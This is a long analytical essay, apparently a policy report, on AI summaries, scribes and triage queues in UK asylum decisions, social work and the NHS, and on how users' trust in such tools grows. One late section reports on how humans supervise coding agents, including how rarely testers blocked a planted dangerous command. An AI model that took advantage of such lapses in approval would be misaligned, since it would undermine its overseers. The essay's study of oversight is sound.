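The Home Office answers that this doesn't matter much because the caseworker still reads everything else. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a parliamentary answer by the minister then responsible, states that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide a claim. If they do, they have a good chance of noticing errors in the summary. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) replies that nobody requires caseworkers to check the summary against the transcript. It argues that reading the summary first will shape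 how a caseworker sees the case, whoever signs the decision. The heart failure study partly supports this argument because its doctors also had all the other information available.

Illingworth's sharper objection is that the 23 minutes were time spent on the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This isn't quite right, because someone who already knows the outline of a story can read it faster without skipping anything, and users did describe the summary as a refresher. But cutting about a third off the reading time is a lot for a refresher, and the Home Office should have checked which pages caseworkers were reading. The pilot's summaries also didn't include references to the transcript, so a caseworker with a doubt had to search for the relevant passage.

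It would be very hard to find out whether a bad summary has ever led to a wrong refusal. Claimants can correct the record of their interview, but they can't see the summary, and the Home Office doesn't tell them it used one. National appeal figures don't help either. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) cites WIRED's report that appeals against asylum decisions have risen sharply, but most of the period described came before the full rollout of the summaries, and appeals rise for many reasons. The official inspector of borders and immigration has asked Open Rights Group for more information while deciding what to inspect next year. An inspector could compare summaries with transcripts and decisions, which campaigners can't do.

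### Notes in social work

Social workers use similar software to write up their conversations with families and adults who need care. In February 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of AI on society, published *Scribe and Prejudice*, a report on this software. The report is based on interviews with 39 social workers and managers in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, conducted between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that gives legal advice on adult social care.

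Many of the social workers liked the tools and said that they saved time. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, Imogen Parker of the institute (2026) writes that social workers could spend considerably more time with the people in their care, but warns of serious consequences if nobody reviews the output properly. The interviews suggest that the quality of review varies. According to an extract on the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* page, social workers take full responsibility for what the tools write, yet differ widely in how reliable they think the tools are. Two families in the same town could therefore have their records checked with very different levels of care. The institute calls councils' own evaluation "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*.

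CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from a Christian charity unrelated to the summary-checking tool of the same name, mentions false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records. It adds that 85 local authorities now use AI transcription in social care. A social worker who takes over a case would have to take such a warning seriously, and it could count against a parent in a decision about a child, though that consequence is a guess. Interviews with 39 staff can show that errors happen and how people deal with them, but not how many records are wrong or whether a wrong record has changed a council's decision about anyone.

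### What would have to happen to Mrs Ellis

The critics are right about Mrs Ellis only if the scribe leaves out her breathlessness, the GP signs the note without noticing the omission, the doctor who sees her in the spring thinks less about her heart as a result, and she gets worse because of the delay.

Audits have shown that errors are common in AI drafts. Some errors remain after doctors sign the drafts, since patients have found them in signed notes and letters. How often this happens is uncertain, because the planted-error test used replies to messages, not notes from the doctors' own consultations.

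The evidence for the third step is stronger for text written by people than for text written by AI. For text that people wrote, the sickle cell experiment shows that wording can change treatment, and the heart failure study makes it likely that this happens with real patients. For AI-written text, there is only the experiment with medical students and the Home Office pilot, which found no effect after specialists had removed the bad summaries. If three letters written by a nurse can influence readers, a page of fluent AI prose probably can too, so the critics are probably right here. But this is an inference, and the size of the effect is unknown.

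The last step, harm to patients' health, is almost entirely inferred. Patients have described delays and wrong treatment that followed from mistakes in their records, but people made most of those mistakes. Neither the heart failure study nor the experiment with medical students measured whether anyone's health suffered.

Supporters can fairly reply that a hurried GP might also have left out the breathlessness, and that the second doctor can ask Mrs Ellis how she has been feeling, so she might mention the stairs again. That is some protection, but perhaps less than it sounds, because the emergency doctors in the heart failure study could also talk to their patients and the triage line still seems to have influenced them.

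## When does sorting a queue amount to deciding?

A triage queue can affect patients before anyone reads their messages, whereas notes and summaries affect patients through the people who read them. When staff have more cases than they can handle, the order of the queue determines who waits. It can also determine who handles a case and how closely they look at it. Sorting is still easy to think of as administration because it rejects nobody.

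### The message at number 80

Suppose a GP practice opens on Monday with 100 messages and enough staff time to answer 60. Software has ranked them by urgency. One patient, Mrs Ellis, has written that she is sleeping badly and now needs three pillows. Having to sleep propped up can be a sign of heart failure, so a doctor would want to see her soon. The software has treated her message as a sleep complaint and ranked it 80th.

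The staff work down the list and stop at 60. On Tuesday 60 new messages arrive, and the software sorts them together with the 40 left over. If it ranks them as it ranked Monday's, about 47 go above hers, in addition to the 19 leftovers already there. That puts her at number 67, so she again gets no answer. On Wednesday she is at number 54 and gets an answer late in the day.

In a busier practice she could wait much longer. If more than about 76 messages arrive each day, over 60 of them go above hers, and she falls further behind every day until there is a lull or someone checks the bottom of the list.

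Nobody decided that Mrs Ellis should wait. The GP answered 60 messages in a sensible order, and the practice manager never saw hers, which was number 80. A doctor at least has to see a draft, but a message can stay at number 80 without anyone signing off on it.

The mistake is also hard to trace. The practice's log will show a reply after two days, which looks normal. To find the error, somebody would have to know where the message was in the queue on Monday and realise that it belonged higher. If Mrs Ellis goes to hospital on Tuesday night instead, her hospital record will mention heart failure but probably not the message waiting in the practice's inbox.

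Even so, the software may be an improvement. Suppose ten of Monday's messages are urgent and the software ranks nine of them in the top 60. Answering messages in order of arrival would reach only six of the ten that day, on average. But with 60 new messages a day, that method would get everyone an answer by Tuesday. The software helps most of the urgent patients but makes Mrs Ellis wait a day longer than she otherwise might have.

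### X-rays in a new order

*Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) found the same trade-off in a simulation of about a million chest X-rays over 11,000 days, based on data from a Hamburg hospital. A collapsed lung was the most urgent of the eight findings, and the table shows how long those patients' X-rays took to get a report.

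| Order in which radiologists read the X-rays | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80.1 minutes | 890 minutes |
| AI order | 35.6 minutes | 1,178 minutes |
| AI order, set to miss fewer cases | 36.7 minutes | 1,293 minutes |
| AI order with a limit on waiting | 38.5 minutes | 979 minutes |
| Order set by an AI that never errs | 30.3 minutes | 320 minutes |

The AI cut the average wait by more than half, but it missed 18% of collapsed lungs, and those X-rays could end up at the back of the list. Making it more sensitive reduced the misses to 5% but didn't shorten the longest wait. A more sensitive AI also raises more false alarms, which probably went ahead of the cases it still missed. The longest wait is a single extreme case, though, so the exact figures may be partly due to chance.

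Moving any X-ray that had waited past a set limit to the front of the queue worked better. This simple rule removed most of the extra delay in the worst case and added only three minutes to the average wait.

Sorting a queue doesn't add staff time, so moving some patients up makes others wait longer. In the simulation, these were mostly patients with normal X-rays, whose average wait rose from 80 to 114 minutes. That is a reasonable trade for finding collapsed lungs sooner. But the simulated radiologists emptied the list at some point every day, so no one could be left waiting indefinitely. A GP inbox may never be emptied, so a message ranked low could be.

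*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that reordering made little difference to patients. The study analysed 93,326 chest X-rays requested by GPs in a trial at five English NHS trusts. On randomly chosen days, the AI marked for immediate reading any X-ray it classified as abnormal. On the other days, the usual order applied. Radiologists could see the AI's findings every day, so the trial tested only the effect of the order.

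When AI set the order in which X-rays were read, the median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34.1. The median time to a CT scan, the more detailed scan that usually comes next, was 53 days either way. Among the 558 people diagnosed with lung cancer, the median time to diagnosis was 44 days with AI and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals shouldn't use AI to reorder these X-rays.

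Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, says in UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* that "the bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next". Patients still had to wait for a scan, a clinic appointment and a meeting of specialists. Having an X-ray read sooner doesn't help much if the waits that follow are longer. In an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, staff read X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious ones for a CT scan the same day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

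In the trial, the AI classified the X-rays of 55 of the 558 people with cancer as normal. For 22 of them, the radiologist reported something abnormal anyway, and the median time to diagnosis was 50 days. For the other 33, the radiologist also reported a normal X-ray, and the median was 177 days. When both the AI and the radiologist reported something abnormal, the median was 38 days.

The queue can't be blamed for the 177 days, because the figures combine days with and without AI ordering, and some cancers don't show up on an X-ray however soon it is read. There is also little sign that AI ordering made X-rays at the back of the list wait longer. The slowest quarter of reports took at least 93 hours on days with AI ordering and at least 99 hours on days without it. In another 53 cases, the AI flagged the X-ray but the radiologist reported it as normal. Those patients waited a median of 106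 days despite a good place in the queue.

Using AI to prioritize scans seems more useful when doctors can treat patients as soon as they see the scan. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, one hospital deployment cut the median time to detect bleeding in the brain from 512 minutes to 19. In another study, stroke patients got the procedure to reopen a blocked artery 23 minutes sooner. Delay is dangerous in both conditions, so some patients probably benefited, though neither figure measures lives saved. The gain also depends on how scans were prioritized before. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* found that radiologists opened flagged head scans sooner for inpatients and outpatients, with no clear gain for emergency patients, whose scans were presumably already near the front of the queue.

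### Twelve seconds for a normal X-ray

A queue that labels cases may also change how carefully people look at them. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026), Sridharan, Png and colleagues had eight radiologists in Singapore read 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival. After a four-week break, the radiologists read the same X-rays in an order set by AI, which labelled each one normal, non-urgent, urgent or critical. They also had to use a tool that drafted the report from the AI's findings.

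The ordering worked as intended. Radiologists reported critical X-rays a median of 19 minutes into the reading session, compared with 64 minutes for normal ones. In the first round, urgency had made no clear difference to how soon they reported an X-ray. But the median time a radiologist spent on an X-ray labelled normal fell from two minutes to 12 seconds.

Much of this could be harmless. The tool had already drafted the report, so the radiologist had little to write, and may also have remembered some of the X-rays. But the label may have led radiologists to look less carefully, much as a nurse's mention of heart failure seems to have led emergency doctors to order fewer tests for clots. The study didn't measure accuracy, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

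Radiologists removed at least one of the AI's findings from 46.7% of the X-rays, which reassures Sridharan and colleagues and shows that the radiologists were willing to disagree with the AI. But the danger with an X-ray labelled normal is that the AI missed something, and radiologists added a finding on only 33 of the 1,054 X-rays. That may be the right number if the AI missed very little. An independent panel would have to read the X-rays labelled normal to find out.

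A hospital can also use the labels to ration its radiologists' time. Sridharan and colleagues expect that departments with fewer staff may leave X-rays labelled normal or non-urgent until later. If the AI missed a patient's disease, a radiologist would then read that patient's X-ray later and possibly spend less time on it.

### Messages to a doctor

The evidence on patients' messages is weaker. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) tested models that compare two messages at a time, along with information from each patient's record, and pick the more urgent. Repeating these comparisons can put a whole inbox in order. Two models trained for this task ranked messages better, on average, than the alternatives. However, the researchers kept only test cases in which the clinician's response made it clear who was more urgent. That might have excluded Mrs Ellis's remark about pillows, the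 kind of message a practice most needs the software to rank correctly.

The paper notes that a low-ranked message could stay at the bottom of an inbox, and suggests counting how long each message has waited. Some American health systems already require a reply within 72 hours regardless of urgency. This safeguard is sensible, but it works only with enough staff. In an overloaded practice, more and more messages would reach the limit until staff were mostly answering them in order of arrival again.

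Models may also rank some groups of patients too low, and the paper recommends checking for this before anyone uses the models. One group to check may be people with multiple or complex conditions. In Healthwatch's *AI in NHS care*, they complained more often that AI booking systems didn't understand their needs and sent them to the wrong place.

One patient said that information typed into a GP triage system had several times failed to reach the GP they saw, "which led to things being missed". Another had to book through WhatsApp, where the AI offered no option that fitted the problem and closed the request "as actioned". That patient was worse off than Mrs Ellis, because a closed request leaves the queue and the practice's figures may count it as a success.

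Healthwatch collected these accounts from people who chose to share them, so the accounts can't show how common such failures are. The NHS App's trial in Sussex didn't measure that either.

### The Home Office's list of what to do next

In immigration, a low place in the queue can mean that nothing happens. The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool applies rules to immigration records, picks out cases and recommends an action for staff to consider next, in order of priority. The Home Office says IPIC "is not trained", so it seems to use fixed rules rather than learn from data. Campaigners call it AI, but the problem with the queue would be the same whether or not it is.

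*Decision notice* (2024), from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator for data protection and freedom of information, sets out the Home Office's defence of IPIC. The Home Office says the tool only recommends which case a caseworker should deal with next, not whether to grant an application or release somebody on bail. It says staff can reject any recommendation and have no targets for accepting or rejecting them. If they accept one, nothing happens until they enter the action in another system. The Home Office also says it checks a random sample of the data or rules once a year.

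The ICO accepted this description. But it was ruling on whether the Home Office could keep parts of some documents secret, and it didn't test how staff use the tool.

Documents that the Home Office released suggest that rejecting an IPIC recommendation takes more work than accepting one. The campaign group Privacy International reports in *Automating the hostile environment* that officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International fears that officials with heavy caseloads will approve recommendations without much thought.

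There are innocent reasons for such a design. Explanations for rejections help the people who maintain the rules find faults, and an accepted action may be hard to reverse once work on it has begun. But the difference in effort adds up. In a hypothetical case where a rejection takes two minutes to explain and an acceptance takes two seconds, an official with 60 recommendations would save almost two hours by accepting them all instead of rejecting them all. The documents describe the tool's design, but they don't show how officials respond to it.

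The design also makes careless approval hard to detect. The Home Office will have reasons for every rejection but none for acceptances, so an inspector can't tell which acceptances officials considered carefully. A high acceptance rate would be as ambiguous as a low rate of edits to AI drafts. Asking officials to explain a random sample of their acceptances would be more useful, and would also reduce the difference in effort between accepting and rejecting.

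Privacy International and the Home Office disagree about what IPIC's recommendations cover. The group says training materials mention bail conditions, deportations and the EU Settlement Scheme, through which EU citizens apply to stay in the UK. The Home Office denies that IPIC recommends whether to remove someone or what bail conditions to set, and the ICO didn't read the training guide as showing a wider use.

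Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a decision. A recommendation to look at somebody's case next doesn't decide the outcome, but a caseworker can't act on a case that never comes up. The Home Office relied on this point when it argued for secrecy, telling the ICO that people who knew the criteria could make their cases "extremely low priority, thereby effectively evading lawful enforcement action". If a low priority lets people evade enforcement, then the tool strongly affects who faces it.

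A wrong record can also push somebody up the list. Privacy International points out that thousands of people have had the wrong name, photograph or immigration status in immigration records. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) shows how difficult such errors can be to fix. The reprimand concerned a different system, in which inaccurate records led border staff to wrongly detain people for extra checks. Staff had no dedicated way to report the errors, and in the system's first ten days they sent 87 correction requests to a team that could no longer make the changes.

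IPIC remains among the Home Office tools that *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) describes as on trial or in use. In its August 2025 *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, Privacy International asked the ICO to examine IPIC, alleging that human review is sometimes so limited that the tool in effect makes the decision. The allegation would be much easier to judge if the Home Office published how often officials reject each kind of recommendation and how long they spend reviewing it.

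### Comparing an AI queue with the old one

Every way of ordering a queue gets some cases wrong. Order of arrival ignores urgency, and a hurried receptionist may not know that needing three pillows to sleep can be a sign of heart failure. Doctors misjudge urgency too. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Radiology* notes that the priority an emergency doctor gives a scan doesn't always match what the scan shows. So a misranked message isn't enough reason for a practice to switch the software off.

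A fair test compares the AI queue with whatever the practice does now. Many studies compare AI with order of arrival, which is easier to beat than current practice if a receptionist already pulls out messages about chest pain. A practice could follow the lung cancer trial and choose at random which days use the AI order, with the same number of staff on AI days as on other days. Clinicians who don't know where each message ranked would then judge how urgent it was. The AI queue is better if urgent patients get help sooner and fewer of them come to harm, without a few patients waiting far longer than before. Average waits alone can't show this, because in the Hamburg simulation the average wait fell while the longest wait grew.

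The trial would also have to check how much attention staff give to cases near the bottom of the queue. Researchers could plant a few urgent cases there, as Biro and colleagues planted errors in drafts, and see whether staff notice them. For IPIC, experienced caseworkers could review a random sample of cases the tool never recommended, mixed with some it did, without knowing which were which.

Checks of low-ranked messages need large samples. Suppose one message in 100 is urgent and the software puts one in ten of those in the bottom 40% of the list. One in 400 messages in that bottom group would be urgent. A practice that checked 100 of them would have about a 78% chance of finding no urgent messages, and could easily conclude that the queue was safe.

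## Does a good record on paperwork justify trust in harder tasks?

Suppose a GP's AI scribe has drafted 3,000 notes over six months, and nobody has reported a serious error. The supplier now offers a feature that suggests diagnoses, and the GP is inclined to switch it on because the scribe has worked well. Supporters of starting with paperwork hope that trust will grow in roughly this way. The record is some evidence that the scribe is reliable, since somebody would probably have noticed if it had recorded a nonexistent cancer every week. But it is weak evidence about rare serious errors in notes, and even weaker evidence about diagnoses.

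### What calibrated trust requires

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on how people come to rely on machines. It treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and either can occur without the other. A GP may distrust an AI scribe and still sign its note unread because twelve patients are waiting.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Too much trust leads to misuse. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew didn't step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse happens when people trust a machine too little, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits.

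Lee and See want trust to do more than match capability on average. They also consider how finely a person's trust varies with capability, which they call resolution. A GP who feels equally comfortable with a scribe that gets 80% of doses right and one that gets 99% right has poor resolution. They also want trust to be specific. With high functional specificity, the GP might trust the scribe to record what the patient said, doubt its drug doses and have no opinion yet about its diagnoses. With high temporal specificity, the GP would take more care after a software update or in a noisy room.

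Switching on the diagnostic feature because the notes were good shows low functional specificity. Lee and See write that people can trust a machine because of its past performance, because they understand how it works, or because they know what its designers built it for. Six months of notes provides only the first of these grounds, and trust with a single basis can be volatile. Wachter hopes early successes will build enough trust to survive a death, but doctors whose trust rests only on past performance may lose it when the tool fails.

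### What 3,000 clean notes can show

If every note has the same chance p of containing a serious error, regardless of the other notes, the chance that n notes contain none is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. If the true error rate were higher than that, n notes in a row would be free of serious errors less than 5% of the time.

The bound is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. With 3,000 notes, the bound is 0.1%, or one serious error in 1,000 notes.

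That calculation assumes that somebody notices and reports every serious error. If reviewers catch and report only a share d of them, the chance that a note leads to a report is p × d, and the bound on p becomes 3/(n × d). With n = 3,000 and d = 0.4, the bound is 3/1,200, or 0.25%. The GP's clean record is therefore consistent with as many as 2,500 serious errors in a million notes. Reviewers would catch 1,000 of those errors and sign notes containing the other 1,500.

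The 0.4 is an assumption, and probably a generous one. In the test by Biro and colleagues, at most seven of the 20 physicians caught any given planted error. A GP who spots a wrong drug may also correct it without reporting it, so the practice's records would still show nothing. The same adjustment applies to the UCLA trial, where about 15,000 visits without a reported serious harm were compatible with a rate as high as one in 5,000. If the physicians noticed and reported 40% of cases, that upper bound rises to one in 2,000.

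| Rate of serious errors to rule out | Clean notes needed if reviewers report all of them | Clean notes needed if they report 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 75,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 750,000 |

At 3,000 notes every six months, one GP would need more than 12 years to reach 75,000. Twenty-five GPs pooling their records could do it in six months, so a large health service can reach that total if it collects the reports. It could also improve the reviewing, because doubling d lowers the bound as much as doubling n.

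The true rate may be far below the upper bound. But a GP who has seen only a clean record can't distinguish a good scribe from a worse one with any confidence. With d = 0.4, a scribe that makes a serious error in one note in 10,000 would produce 3,000 notes without a reported error about 89% of the time. A scribe that makes five times as many errors would do so about 55% of the time.

The assumptions behind the formula mostly flatter the tool:

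- Errors cluster in difficult consultations, such as those with several speakers or a complicated history. A practice with few of these has seen little of the scribe's worst work, and its record may not hold for other patients.
- The supplier may have changed the software halfway through, so that only the later notes are evidence about the current version.
- Reviewers don't catch every kind of error equally often. If they never notice a certain kind of omission, d is zero for that kind, and even a million clean notes put no limit on how common it is.

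Reviewers may also check less carefully as they come to trust the tool. They would then catch fewer errors, which makes the record look better and raises trust again, even though the scribe hasn't changed.

### Writing a note and making a diagnosis

Even a perfect record on notes would leave the GP's question about diagnosis mostly open. A scribe has to keep the important parts of what people said and put them in order. A diagnosis often depends on something nobody has said yet, and on weighing a common explanation against a rare but dangerous one. A perfect note of Mrs Ellis's visit would record her knee, her breathlessness and the tablet she stopped. A diagnostic tool would have to connect the breathlessness with the stopped tablet and suggest asking how many pillows she sleeps on, which writing 3,000 good notes would not have tested.

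The skills overlap somewhat. A scribe needs some clinical understanding to judge what belongs in a note, and the same language model may do both jobs. If a model that is better at one task is usually better at others, a good record on notes should raise the GP's expectations a little. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, say it is largely an open question whether AI systems can be ranked so consistently across tasks. A poor record on notes, or none, also doesn't mean that a system will do badly at harder tasks. A scribe might mishear drug names in a noisy room and still reason well about a typed case, and the AI in the Swedish mammography trial did well without having written any clinic notes.

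The harder task also needs a lower error rate and is harder to check. A GP can compare a note with a conversation from ten minutes ago, but to check a suggested diagnosis, the GP has to work out the diagnosis themselves.

### How people generalise from one answer

People generalise selectively from an AI's successes. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate at all.

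Wrong answers were more likely than right ones to change people's minds. A statistical model trained on the judgements predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to change what people expected on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to.

Dreyfuss and Raux found that people assume whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI, so a success on a difficult task impresses them more. This is mildly reassuring if doctors regard notes as simple clerical work, because they may then not expect much of an AI scribe's diagnoses. But they may not see the work as simple, since a person would find it very hard to write a page of tidy clinical prose within ten seconds of the patient leaving.

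Vafa and colleagues also show how a more capable model can give worse results when people choose what to use it for. They imagine two models that both do arithmetic perfectly. One can do nothing else, and users soon learn to give it only arithmetic. The other can also do multivariable calculus but fails at simpler single-variable calculus. Users see it solve the harder problems, conclude that it can do any mathematics, and give it single-variable problems, which it gets wrong.

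They then looked for this effect in eight real models. GPT-4 scored best for users willing to rely on a model whenever they thought it was more likely right than wrong, but worst for users who demanded 99% confidence. The gap in the second case was tiny. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best of the smaller models scored 0.392. The scores also came from a simulation of people's beliefs, not from their decisions, and the models are now old. The study is better evidence that people can be overconfident in a strong model than it is of how much harm this overconfidence does.

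People's confidence in an AI also carries over between tasks that have little in common. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one AI system to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. Its answers were scripted to give it a fixed accuracy on each task. People who finished one task with 10 points more confidence in the AI began the next with 3 to 4 points more. Within a task, participants revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as fast as the evidence justified.

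If doctors behave the same way, a GP whose confidence in a scribe rose by 30 points over six months would start with 9 to 12 points of extra confidence in its diagnostic feature, and would be slow to lose it. Nobody has tested this with doctors, and they may separate clinical tasks more carefully than volunteers separate grammar from travel. But the scribe and the diagnostic feature would share a name and a screen, which would make them harder to keep apart.

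People may also expect AI to be more even in its abilities than a person. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered sets of 12 trivia questions and estimated how an AI system or another person would do. Without feedback, they expected the AI to beat their own score by 3.0 questions on average and another person to beat it by 0.8. They also expected the AI's scores to vary less from topic to topic. A GP knows that an excellent surgeon may be poor at diagnosing rashes, but may not expect software to be similarly uneven.

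### What mistakes teach users

Mistakes reduce people's reliance on AI, though perhaps by less than they should. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool that attempted ten diagrams and failed at one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. Those who had seen one failure bid 27 cents on average, and those who had seen five bid 21.

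Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen would have bid up to 45 cents after one failure in ten tries and up to 25 cents after five. The two groups' actual bids differed by only 6 cents. Some participants may have doubted their ability to instruct the tool, which would explain why even those who had seen it succeed nine times out of ten bid so little.

Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, but found no clear difference. That fits poorly with the idea that people judge AI by human standards of difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux did find such an effect with a chatbot that gives advice to parents. They showed about 900 current or expecting parents real answers that were all useless. Some misunderstood the question as a person might, while others were bizarre. 39% of parents asked for a link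 to the chatbot after seeing the bizarre answers, compared with 49% after seeing the more natural ones.

With a scribe, this could make users suspicious of the wrong errors. A GP who sees a note that gives the patient's name as "Gemzar" will probably read the next few notes closely, because the error is absurd. A note that Mrs Ellis "takes her medication irregularly" sounds like something a colleague would write, so it may not reduce the GP's trust in the scribe at all, although it could do her more harm.

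### Trust after longer use

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour. Trust usually rises in longer studies. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71 computer science students before and after a class on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code, and again after a ten-day project with it. Average trust increased throughout, but the students apparently also became clearer about the tool's limits. After the project, they stressed that Copilot needs a competent programmer to check its work and do some tasks by hand.

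*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) also found that people rated AI as more reliable over three rounds of surveys. Professionals seem to respond similarly. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) cites a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics experts came to trust an AI system while recognising that it was imperfect.

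Some people trust a tool before it has much of a record. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that 22 of 63 people who had briefly tried a tool for reviewing research said they would accept its summaries and reports without further checks. They can't have learned much about its errors in that time. The same people found the tool easy to use, and the paper suggests that fluent, confident output makes checking feel less necessary.

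Rising trust is a problem only if people trust the tool more than its accuracy justifies. Surveys of attitudes can't show whether they do, and how people use the tool is better evidence.

### Approving and interrupting coding agents

The best data on behaviour over months comes from software engineering. A coding agent is an AI system that carries out programming tasks through a series of actions, such as editing files and running commands. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval for all actions.

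New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests they weren't simply growing complacent. They interrupted in about 9% of turns (a turn is the agent's work between a user's instruction and its next stop), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

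The figures don't establish that, though it is plausible. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction no matter how closely users watch. People who disliked the tool probably left before their 750th session. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. In 17% of cases, users interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had enough help to continue alone. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* treats the increase as less significant, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

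Data from outside the company shows that users actively supervise the agent, though they evidently do most of it after seeing its work. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that Claude Code users interrupted only 3.5% to 5.2% of the time but objected to the result after about 46% of their prompts. This was true even of people who left all the code-writing to the agent.

The evidence for complacency is strongest for the permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone is weak evidence of complacency. The company therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in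 a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures in August 2026 to justify making its own automated check the default on several plans, in place of human approval, so it had a reason to want people to do badly. The testers also had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects. Even so, the drop from 17% to 5% is hard to explain without some loss of attention. The drop also shows how misleading a clean record can be. With no reported errors in 3,000 outputs, the upper bound on the rate of serious errors is about 0.6% if reviewers catch 17% of them and 2% if they catch 5%.

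Experience therefore probably brings both complacency and skill, in different parts of the job. People seem to stop reading requests that are nearly always fine but keep thinking about choices that matter to them. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Tiredness may also play a part. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, those who found monitoring more demanding were also more likely to say they approved code they didn't fully understand. To measure the net effect of experience, researchers would have to give beginners and experienced users the same faulty work and count the faults each group caught.

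It isn't clear how much of this applies to scribes. Anthropic points out that programmers can run code and see whether it works, whereas in medicine it may take as much expertise to check an answer as to produce it. A GP who signs notes unread is close to approving them automatically. But a GP can't watch a scribe at work and interrupt when it goes wrong, because the note arrives finished.

### When familiarity helps

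Supporters can reply that people learn a tool's weaknesses by using it. Someone who has used a scribe for six months knows that it confuses two similar drug names and struggles when a patient's daughter joins the conversation. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026), a study of people fixing database code with AI, one participant trusted the model "without doubt" on questions of syntax after seeing it answer them well many times. Others gave it only tasks they thought it could handle. Trusting the model with some tasks and not others is close to the functional specificity that Lee and See recommend, and the participants had learned to do this by using the tool.

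Syntax is ideal for this kind of learning because bad syntax produces an error message within seconds, the user can see what went wrong, and the next question is much like the last. When people get little feedback on a tool's performance, they fall back on rules of thumb that lead them to trust it too much or too little, according to work by Lu and Yin cited in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026).

Good feedback doesn't guarantee the right lesson either. Dreyfuss and Raux gave people 60 chances to assign a maths problem to a human or to ChatGPT and told them the result each time. The problems came in two colour-coded sets. Humans solved 78% of one set and 23% of the other, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the second set. When the AI had a name and a human manner, 55% of participants ended up choosing the best policy and 34% chose the AI for both sets.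 When the researchers presented it as a plain "black box", 73% chose the best policy and 15% chose the AI for both. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but most people did learn. Suppliers who give a scribe a friendly name and personality may be making it harder for doctors to learn when to rely on it.

A GP who uses the scribe regularly should learn fairly well to catch errors that can be seen and recognised on the page, such as a wrong dose or a daughter's symptoms recorded as the patient's. The GP will probably learn little about omissions, because their consequences may appear months later in front of a different doctor, who has no reason to connect them with the scribe. The GP may then know the scribe's visible mistakes well and assume that it makes no others.

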